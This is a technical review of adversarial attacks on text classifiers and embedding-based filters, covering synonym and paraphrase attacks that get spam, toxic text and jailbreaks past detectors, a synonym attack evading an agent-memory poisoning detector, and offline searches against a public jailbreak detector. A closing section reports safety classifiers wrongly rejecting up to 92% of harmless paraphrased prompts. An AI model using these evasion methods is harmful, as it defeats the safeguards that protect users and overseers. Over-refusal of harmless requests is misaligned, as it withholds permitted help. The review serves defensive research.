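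Sultana and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to act as classifiers, then attacked them. Both have since fallen well behind the best language models. Of the texts the models correctly caught before the attack, the following share got through after it.

| Texts | GPT-4o, full method | GPT-4o, simple method | Llama, full method | Llama, simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
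| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| False political statements | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% |

An earlier method, which asked a language model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases without analysing the target's answers, succeeded on at most about 1% of texts. This suggests that the new attacks worked more because of that feedback than because of fluent paraphrasing alone. With GPT-4o, the full method cost seven cents per message, which is negligible for a spammer who plans to send the result to a million phones.

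Sultana and colleagues then tested the successful rewrites on classifiers that had not been used in the attack. One of these, a BERT model for detecting toxic comments, had caught every unaltered comment but missed 68% of the rewrites by GPT-4o and 91% of those by Llama. This result is the most relevant to embedding classifiers because the attacker never queried the BERT model.

The success rates are better read as upper limits, because it is hard to know how many of these rewrites count as failures of the classifier. Sultana and colleagues read the rewrites and found that the toxic comments had become less aggressive, so BERT may sometimes have been right to let them through. Spam rewrites often had a placeholder in place of the link or phone number. The researchers point out that a spammer can put the number back, but they did not test whether the filter would then catch the message. The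 Llama version of the similarity checker also gave high scores to rewrites that kept only fragments of the original.

### What defences gain under one set of rules

Most papers that propose a defence choose their own attack settings, so their results are hard to compare. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested eleven defences for BERT under the same rules. The attacker could consider at most 50 substitutes per word, change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a film review, and make at most 50 queries per word of text. Sentence similarity had to stay above 0.84, and the defender did not know the attacker's synonym list.

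The table shows some of the results against TextFooler.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, under attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Attacked texts added to training | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 19.4% |
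| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 92.3% | 22.0% |

FreeLB and FreeLB++ are forms of adversarial training. Instead of swapping words, they alter the vectors that represent the input tokens, and train the classifier to get the altered input right:

min over θ of the average of max over δ of L(θ; X + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here X is the input vectors, δ the alteration, y the correct label, θ the classifier's weights and L its error. The inner step looks for the alteration that increases the error most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error. FreeLB keeps the alteration within a very small limit, ε. Li and colleagues removed this limit and let the inner step search for longer. The resulting method, FreeLB++, was the best defence against TextFooler on both datasets.

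ASCC trains the classifier on mixtures of a word's vector and its synonyms' vectors. SAFER classifies many copies of a text, each with words replaced by random synonyms, and combines the results. RanMASK does the same but hides random words instead of replacing them.

The defences lowered clean accuracy by at most 4.3 percentage points (ASCC on IMDB), and FreeLB++ raised it slightly. They helped against attacks, but even FreeLB++ got about half the attacked texts wrong. The ranking also depended on the attack. Against BERT-Attack, which like BAE takes its substitutes from BERT, RanMASK did better than FreeLB++ on AG News (49.5% against 41.8%).

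One of the benchmark's findings bears on defences that hide information. SAFER can combine its copies by averaging their scores or by letting them vote. Under TextFooler on AG News, its accuracy was 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting. Li and colleagues doubt that voting makes the classifier so much more robust. The copies nearly always agree, so a single substitution rarely changes the vote and TextFooler has no feedback to guide its search. An attack designed to work without graded scores might do much better. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging when researchers want to show that a defence works.

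SAFER's accuracy under attack (with averaging) rose from 31.8% to 46.6% when the researchers gave it the attacker's synonym list, which a real defender would not have.

### Do the rewrites keep the meaning?

All of these success rates are calculated on the assumption that the original label still fits the rewritten text, which is obviously false for some texts. TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and this counted as a success because BERT no longer classified the review as positive.

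Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked crowd workers whether successful examples from TextFooler and an older synonym attack, GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of the original text. The workers saw each example next to its original, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the meaning was preserved from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Ten workers rated each example, and there were 100 examples for each combination of attack and dataset. The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set as the standard. A grammar checker also found additional errors in half of TextFooler's examples.

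People's judgements of whether a rewrite preserves the original meaning depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning. Papers that introduce attacks have often asked people about similarity.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) were much more critical in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful examples from four attacks (TextFooler, BAE, BERT-Attack and PWWS, which uses a thesaurus) fail to preserve meaning. They based this estimate on ratings of single substitutions, not whole texts. For each attack, crowd workers saw 100 substitutions, each in a window of eleven words, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the meaning survived. Only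 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 3% of BAE's scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

Hauser and colleagues then calculated how often every substitution in a text would be acceptable. If a share q of single substitutions is acceptable and a text contains i substitutions, the chance that all are acceptable is qⁱ. With q = 0.24, that is 24% for one substitution, 6% for two and 1.4% for three. Averaging over the number of words that TextFooler changed gives about 4%.

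This calculation assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues believe this makes the estimate too high, since a reader who sees several odd words may be less forgiving. The estimate could also be too low. If some texts consist of words with good synonyms, acceptable substitutions will cluster in those texts, and more than 4% of the examples will be entirely acceptable. The standard is also strict, because a single poor substitution makes the whole text invalid.

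The changes affect people much less when they only have to name the label. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that crowd workers were only 2% less accurate on rewritten IMDB reviews than on the originals. For *TF-Attack* (2024), which targets large language models, people's accuracy was 93% on the originals and 87% on the rewrites. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's study, readers got the sentiment right for 90% to 96% of the originals and 79% to 85% of the rewrites by TextFooler and BAE. So most of the rewrites in these studies still conveyed the same overall opinion, even if they did not say quite the same thing. In a 2020 comparison of several attacks, *Elephant in the Room* reports that stronger attacks tended to produce less readable text.

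For spam, the right standard probably lies between these two. A message with a clumsy synonym can still sell something, but it fails if the reader doesn't understand or trust the offer. None of these human studies used spam, so it is unclear how many rewrites would meet that standard.

To find out why so many substitutions go wrong, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news items (*How Far Are We from Real Synonym Substitution Attacks?*). Only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms for the sense in which the word was used, while 75% were synonyms for a different sense. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in a travel warning but not in "I highly recommend it".

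The other ways of finding substitutes did no better. Of 30 candidates from the word vectors that TextFooler uses, only about one was a synonym of the original word in any of its senses. When BERT filled the gap, an average of 0.6 candidates in 30 were synonyms in the right sense, and a few were opposites. Chiang and Lee used the thesaurus WordNet to decide what counts as a synonym, so these figures leave out words that would work in context, as "picture" might for "film" in a review. Even so, many of the words that these "synonym attacks" consider are clearly not synonyms.

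### Stricter attacks succeed less often

To test whether bad substitutions explained all of TextFooler's successes, Morris and colleagues tightened its filters until human judges agreed on average that the meaning survived. The new version, TFAdjusted, requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new word and 0.98 between the old and new sentence, and rejects a change if a grammar checker finds new errors. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp and from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR.

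Hauser and colleagues found a similar decline and traced much of it to a detail in TextFooler's program. After each change, the program compared the sentence with the previous version instead of the original. A series of small changes could therefore lead far from the original without breaking the rule.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
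| 0.5 | none | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, from the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, from the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, from the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, from the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Correcting the comparison alone removed about 60 percentage points on AG News. BERT is evidently far more robust to careful synonym substitution than TextFooler's headline figures suggest.

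These results also help show whether a spammer who keeps trying will eventually get any message through, which the fixed tests left open. Morris and colleagues ran TFAdjusted's strict rules with a more thorough search, which used about 4,430 queries per text instead of 27, but the success rate on MR rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%. So with a limited set of close synonyms, most texts seem to have no successful rewrite, and a minority have one that is easy to find.

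That helps someone who wants to block a particular message. It helps less against a spammer, who can start from a different message. If 10% of drafts have a successful rewrite and the drafts are independent, a spammer who writes 20 of them has an 88% chance that at least one will work. The strict attacks also only swap single words, while spammers can restructure sentences or add new ones.

Some of the remaining successful attacks may not use real synonyms either. Chiang and Lee noticed that TFAdjusted often changes only the form of a word, such as "recommend" to "recommends", because words that differ only in their endings have very similar vectors. The grammar checker should catch this, but when they put an average of 4.4 verbs per text into the wrong form, it reported only about one error. A message with such errors would look careless, but readers would still understand it, and spam often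 has poor grammar anyway.

### When an embedding decides what counts as the same meaning

Nearly all of these attacks use a sentence embedding to check that a rewrite has kept the original meaning. This is a problem when the classifier being tested also uses embeddings. The defence works only if texts with the same meaning have similar embeddings, while the check works only if texts with similar embeddings have the same meaning. If either assumption fails, the test can give the wrong answer.

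A loose filter makes the classifier look worse than it is. Chiang and Lee replaced words in news items with synonyms, antonyms or random words, and measured the similarity between the Universal Sentence Encoder's vectors before and after. Antonyms lowered the similarity by about as much as synonyms did. Substituting ten random common words still left it at roughly 0.8, not far below the thresholds that many attacks use. A filter based on this similarity therefore passes some rewrites that reverse the meaning, and if the classifier correctly changes its answer, the test counts that as a failure.

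Garg and Ramakrishnan also found that similarity scores did not match readers' judgements. The version of their BAE attack that both replaces and inserts words had higher similarity scores than the version that only replaces them, but readers found its results less natural and recognised the sentiment less often.

A strict filter can have the opposite effect, and for embedding classifiers this is the greater danger. Suppose that the filter and the classifier use the same encoder, that all embeddings have length 1, and that the head computes s = w·e + b. If the filter requires a cosine similarity of at least c, the two embeddings can be at most √(2 − 2c) apart, so the score can change by at most

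‖w‖ · √(2 − 2c)

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. For c = 0.98, the limit is 0.2‖w‖. No rewrite that passes the filter can change the answer for a text whose score is further than that from the threshold. This holds however badly the encoder handles synonyms. If "assurance" instead of "guarantee" sent the embedding to the other side of the space, the filter would simply discard that rewrite, and the classifier would never have to face it. The test would be removing the very cases it should be looking for.

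The overlap is only partial in the published experiments because the attacked classifiers had their own fine-tuned encoders. It would be much larger if someone ran TFAdjusted against a typical embedding classifier. TFAdjusted's sentence filter is a version of BERT that learned similarity from the same kinds of sentence pairs as the encoder in the SMS spam study.

Some evidence suggests that strict filters exclude good rewrites. Hauser and colleagues found that human judges were more likely to accept substitutions with higher similarity scores, so the scores are informative. But they also found acceptable substitutions well below TFAdjusted's thresholds. When Morris and colleagues removed only the sentence filter, the attack's success rate on IMDB rose from 13.9% to 45.0%. Some of the additional successes must have changed the meaning and others must have been fair, but nobody can tell how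 many of each without human ratings.

Asking a language model to judge similarity, as Sultana and colleagues did, avoids this circularity but introduces other errors. It is safer to keep the automatic filter loose, have people judge the rewrites that fool the classifier, and count only those they accept.

### From fine-tuned BERT to a fixed encoder

These experiments used fine-tuned BERT classifiers, whereas an embedding classifier uses a fixed encoder. The search works on either kind because it needs only the classifier's outputs. But its success rate could be higher or lower against an embedding classifier, and there are reasons to expect either.

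Fine-tuning may make a classifier depend on particular words. Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times in the AG News training data, while their replacements occurred a median of 18 times. A fixed encoder does not depend on the training set in this way, because it learned its vectors from far more text. That should help with rare synonyms, although the head could still rely on directions that those synonyms affect.

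A classifier with a fixed encoder can't use FreeLB++ or any other defence that retrains the encoder. Its builder can only train the head to tolerate changes in the finished embedding. The attacker may also be able to download the same encoder and search for rewrites offline.

Training an encoder to recognise similar sentences does not solve the problem by itself, at least after fine-tuning. In *RobustSentEmbed*, Asl, Panzade and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned SimCSE, a BERT encoder trained this way, on seven tasks, and TextFooler still succeeded on 73% of texts on average. It succeeded on 37% with their own encoder, which had also been trained on deliberately altered inputs. They also attacked similarity ratings for pairs of sentences, which depend more directly on how close the embeddings are. Five attacks succeeded on 23% to 32% of pairs with SimCSE and on 8% to 13% with the new encoder.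 These attacks used the usual automatic filters, so stricter rules about meaning would presumably lower all the figures.

One cannot estimate the robustness of a fixed encoder by testing it on rewrites that fooled a fine-tuned one. In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary BERT with a version trained to give similar embeddings to texts and their altered copies, after fine-tuning both on AG News. Of the TextFooler rewrites that fooled ordinary BERT, only 20% also fooled the other version. But when TextFooler was run directly against that version, it succeeded on 81% of texts, compared with 88% for ordinary BERT. The extra training had mostly changed which rewrites worked, and an attacker who could query the new classifier could still find them for most texts.

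## How far synonyms and insertions move an embedding

An attack's success rate depends on the encoder, the head and the attacker's search, so measuring the embeddings directly helps isolate the encoder's part. With two widely used sentence encoders, replacing one word with a synonym turns the embedding by about 9 or 18 degrees on average, depending on the encoder. This is less than an antonym or a negation turns it, but paraphrasing the whole sentence turns the embedding about as far as negating the sentence does. Added text also moves the embedding, usually more when it comes at the start.

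### One changed word

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences based on 1,200 English words, along with altered versions of each sentence. They measured the angle between the embeddings of each original sentence and its altered versions. At 0° the two vectors point the same way (a cosine similarity of 1), and at 90° the similarity is zero. The table gives average angles for Sentence-BERT, SimCSE and the language model Llama 3 used as an encoder.

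| Change to the sentence | Sentence-BERT | SimCSE | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 18.1° | 9.4° | 12.4° |
| One word replaced by an antonym | 27.2° | 21.0° | 17.0° |
| Active voice changed to passive | 25.1° | 15.5° | 27.1° |
| Negation added | 38.5° | 26.8° | 21.8° |
| Whole sentence paraphrased | 42.6° | 26.2° | 27.2° |
| Same word used in a different sense | 75.5° | 57.8° | 52.5° |

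In all three encoders, a synonym turns the embedding vector less than an antonym does, which supports the case for embeddings. Paraphrases are a bigger problem because they turn the vector more than twice as far as a single synonym does, and with Sentence-BERT and Llama 3 they turn it further than a negation does. This fits the tests on scam messages, where paraphrases got far more spam past BERT than random word edits did.

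A small movement doesn't show that the encoder represents a word and its replacement as similar, because one word may have little effect on the embedding of a longer text. In *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026) took 500 excerpts from two books, averaging 46 words, and replaced one to three words in each with either synonyms or random words. For example, "good relations" became "right relations" in the synonym version and "than relations" in the random one. They encoded the excerpts with a GPT-style language model and averaged the token vectors. With one word replaced, the two sets of cosine similarities differed by only about 0.00006, so the random-word versions stayed practically as close to the originals as the synonym versions did. An encoder trained on sentence similarity might separate them better, and a classifier head might detect a difference that cosine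 similarity doesn't capture.

### Adding up several swaps

Suppose that no single swap moves the embedding by more than ε. Then r swaps can't move it by more than rε, since r steps of length ε at most can't end further away than that. The score of a linear head changes by w·(e′ − e), which is never more than the length of w times the length of the movement. So

|s′ − s| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖e′ − e‖ ≤ rε‖w‖

In the three-number example from the first section, the spam message scored 2.3 and the head's weights were w = (3, −1, −2), so ‖w‖ = √(9 + 1 + 4) = 3.74. If ε is 0.1, two swaps can lower the score by at most 2 × 0.1 × 3.74 = 0.75. The example's two synonyms moved the embedding by 0.17 and lowered the score by 0.6. Lowering the score to zero would take at least seven swaps, and the message has only four words, so no synonym attack on it could succeed.

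The guarantee is much weaker with real encoders. For embeddings of length 1, the average angles for one synonym swap correspond to distances of 0.32 with Sentence-BERT and 0.16 with SimCSE. Two such embeddings are at most 2 apart, so the bound is uninformative after seven swaps with Sentence-BERT or 13 with SimCSE. In practice this happens after fewer swaps, because ε has to be the largest possible movement, not the average.

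The bound also assumes the worst case, in which every swap moves the embedding directly opposite to the head's weight vector. Sentence-BERT's embeddings had 384 numbers in this study, so a movement of 0.32 in a random direction would typically change the score by only about 0.32/√384 = 0.016 times ‖w‖. This may partly explain why random synonyms did little harm in the SMS study, while TextFooler, which picks its substitutes by their effect on the score, did a lot.

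### A detector that synonyms got past

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) states the same bound for attacks on the memory of AI agents. Such an agent stores notes as embeddings and retrieves those closest to a user's question. An attacker's malicious note must therefore lie close to users' questions to be retrieved. Gowda's detector compares each new note with recent questions and rejects the note if its similarity score is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless notes.

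Gowda proves that an attacker would gain nothing from small, smooth movements of the embedding, because any that lower the note's highest similarity to a question also make retrieval less likely. The proof doesn't cover word changes, which make the embedding jump. Gowda's simulated attacker used a list of more than 60 synonym pairs to replace an average of 3.8 to 5.1 words per note, depending on the attack. Between 80% and 100% of the notes evaded the detector, and the agent retrieved them as often as before.

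Gowda's explanation is that synonyms hardly move the embedding. This explains why the notes are still retrieved but not how they evade the detector, since by the same bound the detector's score hardly moves either. The similarity fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, which could only get a note past the detector if it was already just above the threshold. Retrieval is less sensitive to small changes because it depends on rank, so a note can lose a little similarity and still be among the five closest. For a classifier, likewise, a small ε protects only those texts whose scores are further than rε‖w‖ from the threshold.

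(Gowda uses 0.004 for ε, far below the distances of 0.16 and 0.32 above. It is about the size of the change in similarity per swap, so it probably describes the score and not the movement of the whole embedding.)

Gowda then added a second test, which compares how often short sequences of letters occur in a new note and in harmless notes. A synonym changes the letters even if it keeps the meaning. The combined detector rejects a note that fails either test. For an attack called InjecMEM, the share of synonym-edited notes the detector caught (the true positive rate) rose from 0.00 to 0.40. For the other two attacks, the rate stayed at 0.80 and 1.00.

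The improvement probably has little to do with synonyms. Detection of unedited InjecMEM notes rose by the same amount, from 0.20 to 0.60, so the letter statistics seem to reflect something about how those notes are written. Gowda gives no false-alarm rate for this comparison, and rejecting a note when either test fails can only add to the first test's false alarms. The figures of 0.80 and 1.00 are also hard to reconcile with an evasion rate of 80% to 100%. Gowda calibrated the detector differently in different experiments, which may explain some of the gap, but the true evasion rate remains uncertain.

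### Added text, by length and position

In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) added placeholder text (an extended "lorem ipsum") to the beginning, middle or end of 200 texts from each of five collections, including medical papers, essays and product reviews. The added text ranged from 5% to 100% of the original's length. Longer insertions caused a larger drop in cosine similarity to the original embedding at all three positions.

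The table shows the average similarity when the added text made up 20% of the total. It groups the encoders by how they represent token order.

| Type of encoder | Added at the start | Added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A learned vector for each position, as in BERT | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary positions | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi, which favours nearby tokens | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Lee and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. Developers usually cut off the ends of long training texts, so the encoder is trained more on early positions. But in their own test, Lee and colleagues also cut off the ends of texts that were too long for the encoder. Some of the insertions at the end may therefore never have reached it, as happened with the email filter that read only 32 tokens, and this could exaggerate the difference.

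*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* reports a similar pattern for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. On one dataset in this 2025 study, the embedding of the full text had a similarity of 0.87 with that of its beginning, 0.75 with that of its middle and 0.73 with that of its end. Writers often put the main point first, which would produce the same result without any bias in the encoder. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences of their texts and estimated how much each sentence contributed to the embedding. Earlier sentences still contributed more, but the correlation with position was weak (between −0.08 and −0.13), so position explained less than 2% of the variation in sentences' contributions.

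Removing text had less effect than adding it. Deleting half of the sentences from the middle of a text still left a median similarity of 0.95 to the original. This is convenient for document search but worrying for a filter, because one harmful sentence in the middle of a long text may barely change the embedding.

### Dilution, and splitting the text

Lee and colleagues also found that a document's embedding is close to a weighted sum of its sentences' embeddings. The best-fitting sum accounted for 88% of the variation on average. A linear head's score for a document should therefore be roughly a weighted average of the scores its sentences would get on their own. Harmless sentences then dilute a message much as harmless tokens did in the first section's estimate, except that their position also matters.

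Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sales pitch scores 2.3 and two harmless sentences score −1 each. With equal weights, the message scores 0.1, and the filter barely blocks it. If the first sentence instead has a weight of 0.40, the second 0.35 and the third 0.25, the message scores 0.32 with the pitch first and −0.18 with the pitch last. Moving the pitch to the end therefore gets the message past the filter.

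A filter can avoid this by encoding each sentence separately and blocking the message if any sentence scores above the threshold. The pitch then scores 2.3 regardless of where it appears or how many harmless sentences surround it. Splitting long documents is common in search, but Lee and colleagues did not test it as a defence.

Splitting messages into sentences causes more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, independently of one another, it will block 18% of harmless messages with 20 sentences. To block only 1% of those messages, it would have to flag only about one harmless sentence in 2,000, and the stricter threshold would also let more spam through. Splitting also removes context, so a warning that quotes a scam looks like the scam itself.

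An attacker can also adapt by putting the harmless words in the same sentence as the pitch, or by spreading the pitch over several sentences that look innocent individually. Splitting the text into phrases helps against the first trick but makes the second easier. Splitting still looks worthwhile against insertions, though it probably makes synonyms more effective, since each word becomes a larger part of the encoder's input.

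### Close embeddings, different meanings

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested whether embeddings reflect meaning more than wording. For each pair of paraphrases, they made a third sentence by changing the meaning of one paraphrase while keeping most of its words. For example, "you need to get somebody like Warren to do it" became "you don't need to", while the true paraphrase was "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it". Two annotators checked 200 of the altered sentences and agreed that nearly all had a different meaning.

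Across 29 encoders, a sentence with the wrong meaning was sometimes at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase. This happened in 31% of cases when the wrong sentence used an antonym, 29% when it used a negation, and 21% when it swapped roles, as in "the tiger bites the snake" for "the snake bites the tiger". The best encoder, sentence-t5-large, did much better than most.

The effect can be extreme in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder. A 44-word sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available". When one of the two sentences was negated, their similarity was 0.98.

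A classifier may still tell such sentences apart, because its head can give more weight to the directions in which they differ. But larger weights can also make the score more sensitive to synonyms. Suppose a sentiment classifier must give a sentence with "excellent" a score of at least 1 and the same sentence with "terrible" at most −1. With SimCSE, an antonym moves the embedding by 0.36 on average, so the norm of the head's weight vector, ‖w‖, must be at least 2/0.36, or about 5.6. One synonym moves the embedding by 0.16 and could then change the score by up to 0.9, so two synonyms would flip the answer in the worst case. The head can avoid this only if the encoder moves synonyms and antonyms in different directions.

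Spam and legitimate mail rarely differ by a single "not", so this matters less for spam filters than for filters on chatbot requests, which have to distinguish questions about committing fraud from questions about preventing it.

### The part that all embeddings share

Unrelated texts can also have similar embeddings. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of 38 encoders. Each embedding had length 1, and the averages had lengths from 0.19 to 0.86. They would have been close to zero if the embeddings had pointed equally in all directions. With one multilingual encoder, the average over ten languages pointed in almost the same direction as the English average, so this shared direction seems to come from the encoder rather than the texts.

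Each embedding can be written as e = μ + d, where μ is the average embedding and d is the part that distinguishes the text. For two unrelated texts, the d parts cancel out on average, so the expected cosine similarity is ‖μ‖², which ranges from 0.04 to 0.74 across the encoders. A similarity of 0.75 would be unusually high for unrelated texts with the lowest-mean encoder but typical with the highest-mean one, so similarity thresholds don't transfer between encoders. The shared part μ probably also makes the weighted-sum result above look better than it is, since any set of sentences can reproduce μ.

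A linear head is less affected. Its score is w·d + (w·μ + b), so the mean adds the same constant to every score and training can absorb it into b. Ren and colleagues removed the component along μ from each embedding and found that classification clearly improved for 29 of the 38 encoders and clearly worsened for none, although they had deliberately added encoders with large means. The gains were small, between 0.13 and 0.76 percentage points for the four such encoders they examined most closely. A more drastic correction, rescaling the embeddings to vary equally in every direction, lowered average scores by 0.6 to 5.2 points for all five encoders they tried it on. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* that added words can exploit the shared direction to mislead safeguards that use embeddings, and that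 removing the mean helps against this.

In many encoders, a few coordinates are also much larger than the rest, whatever the text. For example, the embeddings (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but without the first coordinate it is zero, so one uninformative number hides the difference between them. A coordinate mask can remove such a number, but using it to remove a mean that is spread over all 768 coordinates would erase the entire embedding.

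### Overlap in an accurate detector

A classifier can be highly accurate even when the embeddings of some texts from different classes lie close together. In *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, Mashaido and Das (2026) fine-tuned three versions of BERT to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. The detectors sorted prompts into four classes: clean, instruction added at the start, instruction added at the end, and obfuscated. The obfuscated prompts combined fragments of instructions with lookalike letters, invisible characters and emoji. All three detectors were at least 99.3% accurate.

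In one detector's embeddings, however, the closest pair of a clean and an obfuscated prompt was only 1.02 apart, while two clean prompts were 1.71 apart on average. Mashaido and Das call this "latent embedding collapse" and conclude that the detector is fragile despite its high accuracy.

The smallest distance is weak evidence for this, since a single unusual pair among millions can determine it. The average distance between clean and obfuscated prompts was 24.34, with a standard deviation of 4.51. Both numbers are consistent with about 4% of the obfuscated prompts lying among the clean ones and the rest being about 25 away. With four classes of equal size, that 4% would be about 1% of all prompts, close to the 0.7% that the detector got wrong. Much of the overlap may therefore consist of prompts that the detector got wrong, although Mashaido and Das say that it occurs even where the detector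 is right. Some of the overlapping prompts may also have been barely obfuscated, because the program applied each alteration at random.

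## Detectors for harmful prompts and training on rewrites

Companies that run chatbots screen incoming text for prompt injections and for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model ignore its safety training. At least one commercial product uses an embedding classifier for this, but the published evidence for it comes from fixed tests. Training on rewritten texts makes such classifiers considerably harder to fool, though mainly with the kinds of rewrite used in training. Too much of this training makes a detector block so much ordinary text that it becomes useless.

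### Two early detectors

In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) collected 467,057 distinct prompts, 24% of them malicious, and trained three kinds of classifier on embeddings from three encoders. A random forest on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings (1,536 numbers each) did best, with an AUC of 0.764, precision of 0.867 and recall of 0.870. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5.

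Recall normally means the share of malicious prompts caught, but that can't be what it means here. A detector that caught 87% of them with a precision of 0.867 would have an AUC of at least 0.83. The three figures fit together almost exactly if precision and recall are averages over both classes, weighted by size, and the AUC comes from the detector's yes-or-no answers, which makes it equal to balanced accuracy. If r is the share of malicious prompts caught and h the share of harmless prompts let through, then

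(r + h) / 2 = 0.764 and 0.235r + 0.765h = 0.870

which gives r = 0.56 and h = 0.96. On this reading, the forest caught 56% of the malicious prompts and raised false alarms on 4% of the harmless ones. The same calculation for logistic regression gives only 32% caught, with about as many false alarms. A linear head therefore seems to miss much of what the embedding contains.

Ayub and Majumdar compared the forest with four fine-tuned detectors from Hugging Face, and the forest was clearly better on this data. The detectors' AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.59. But 97% of the prompts, before duplicates were removed, came from a single public collection, and the test set was a random fifth of the data. The result therefore mostly shows how well the forest recognises more prompts from the same source. Ayub and Majumdar did not test rewritten prompts.

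Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, built jailbreak detectors on encoders designed for document search. Their data had 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks. Their best detector was a random forest of 100 trees that used 768-dimensional embeddings from an encoder called Snowflake. The table compares it with PromptGuard, a fine-tuned detector from Meta, on three test sets.

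| Test set | Forest, jailbreaks missed | Forest, false alarms | PromptGuard, jailbreaks missed | PromptGuard, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of their own data | 21.9% | 0.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| ToxicChat | 81.3% | 0.2% | 18.7% | 2.0% |
| JailbreakHub | 4.4% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 50.7% |

JailbreakHub, which Galinkin and Sablotny consider the most realistic of the three, comes from the same research project as most of their training data, so the forest may have been trained on many of these jailbreaks or close copies. On ToxicChat, which comes from elsewhere, the forest missed four jailbreaks in five. A forest that used a different encoder missed only 30% of them, with false alarms on 4.6% of the other prompts, so part of the problem may be a threshold that doesn't suit new data.

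They suggest that training a small head on a general-purpose encoder works better than fine-tuning the whole model. The comparison can't establish this, because the fine-tuned detectors were also trained on different data. None of the three test sets consists of prompts rewritten to get past the forest.

### From paper to product

NVIDIA, where Galinkin and Sablotny did this work, now offers such a forest as NemoGuard JailbreakDetect. Its model card describes the product as ready for commercial use and refers to their paper. NVIDIA last updated the documentation in January 2026. NVIDIA's toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots can also load the detector. The documentation calls it the best known public model for detecting jailbreaks, while NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect Overview* limits that claim to the time of release. The paper's three tests provide little evidence for either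 version.

Its main attraction is probably that it needs little computing power. According to NVIDIA's *Support Matrix*, the forest runs on an ordinary processor and the encoder can too. A safety classifier that NVIDIA (2025) released later is a fine-tuned language model with eight billion parameters, which needs much more computing power.

Anyone can download the forest from NVIDIA's *NemoGuard-JailbreakDetect* repository, and the encoder is also public. An attacker can therefore run an exact copy of the detector and try as many rewrites as they like without querying the real one. The fixed tests don't measure how long that search would take.

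### Harmless requests in other words

A detector can also fail by blocking harmless requests because of how they are worded. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, 2026) tested five widely used safety classifiers: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. These are language models, the main competitors of classifiers that use small heads on fixed embeddings. At their default settings, they rejected between 5% and 92% of paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts.

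The prompts came from two collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (a typical example is "how do I kill a Python process"), so these rates don't reflect everyday use. They also don't measure how often rewording a prompt changed the verdict, since a classifier that rejects 92% of the paraphrases probably rejected most of the originals too.

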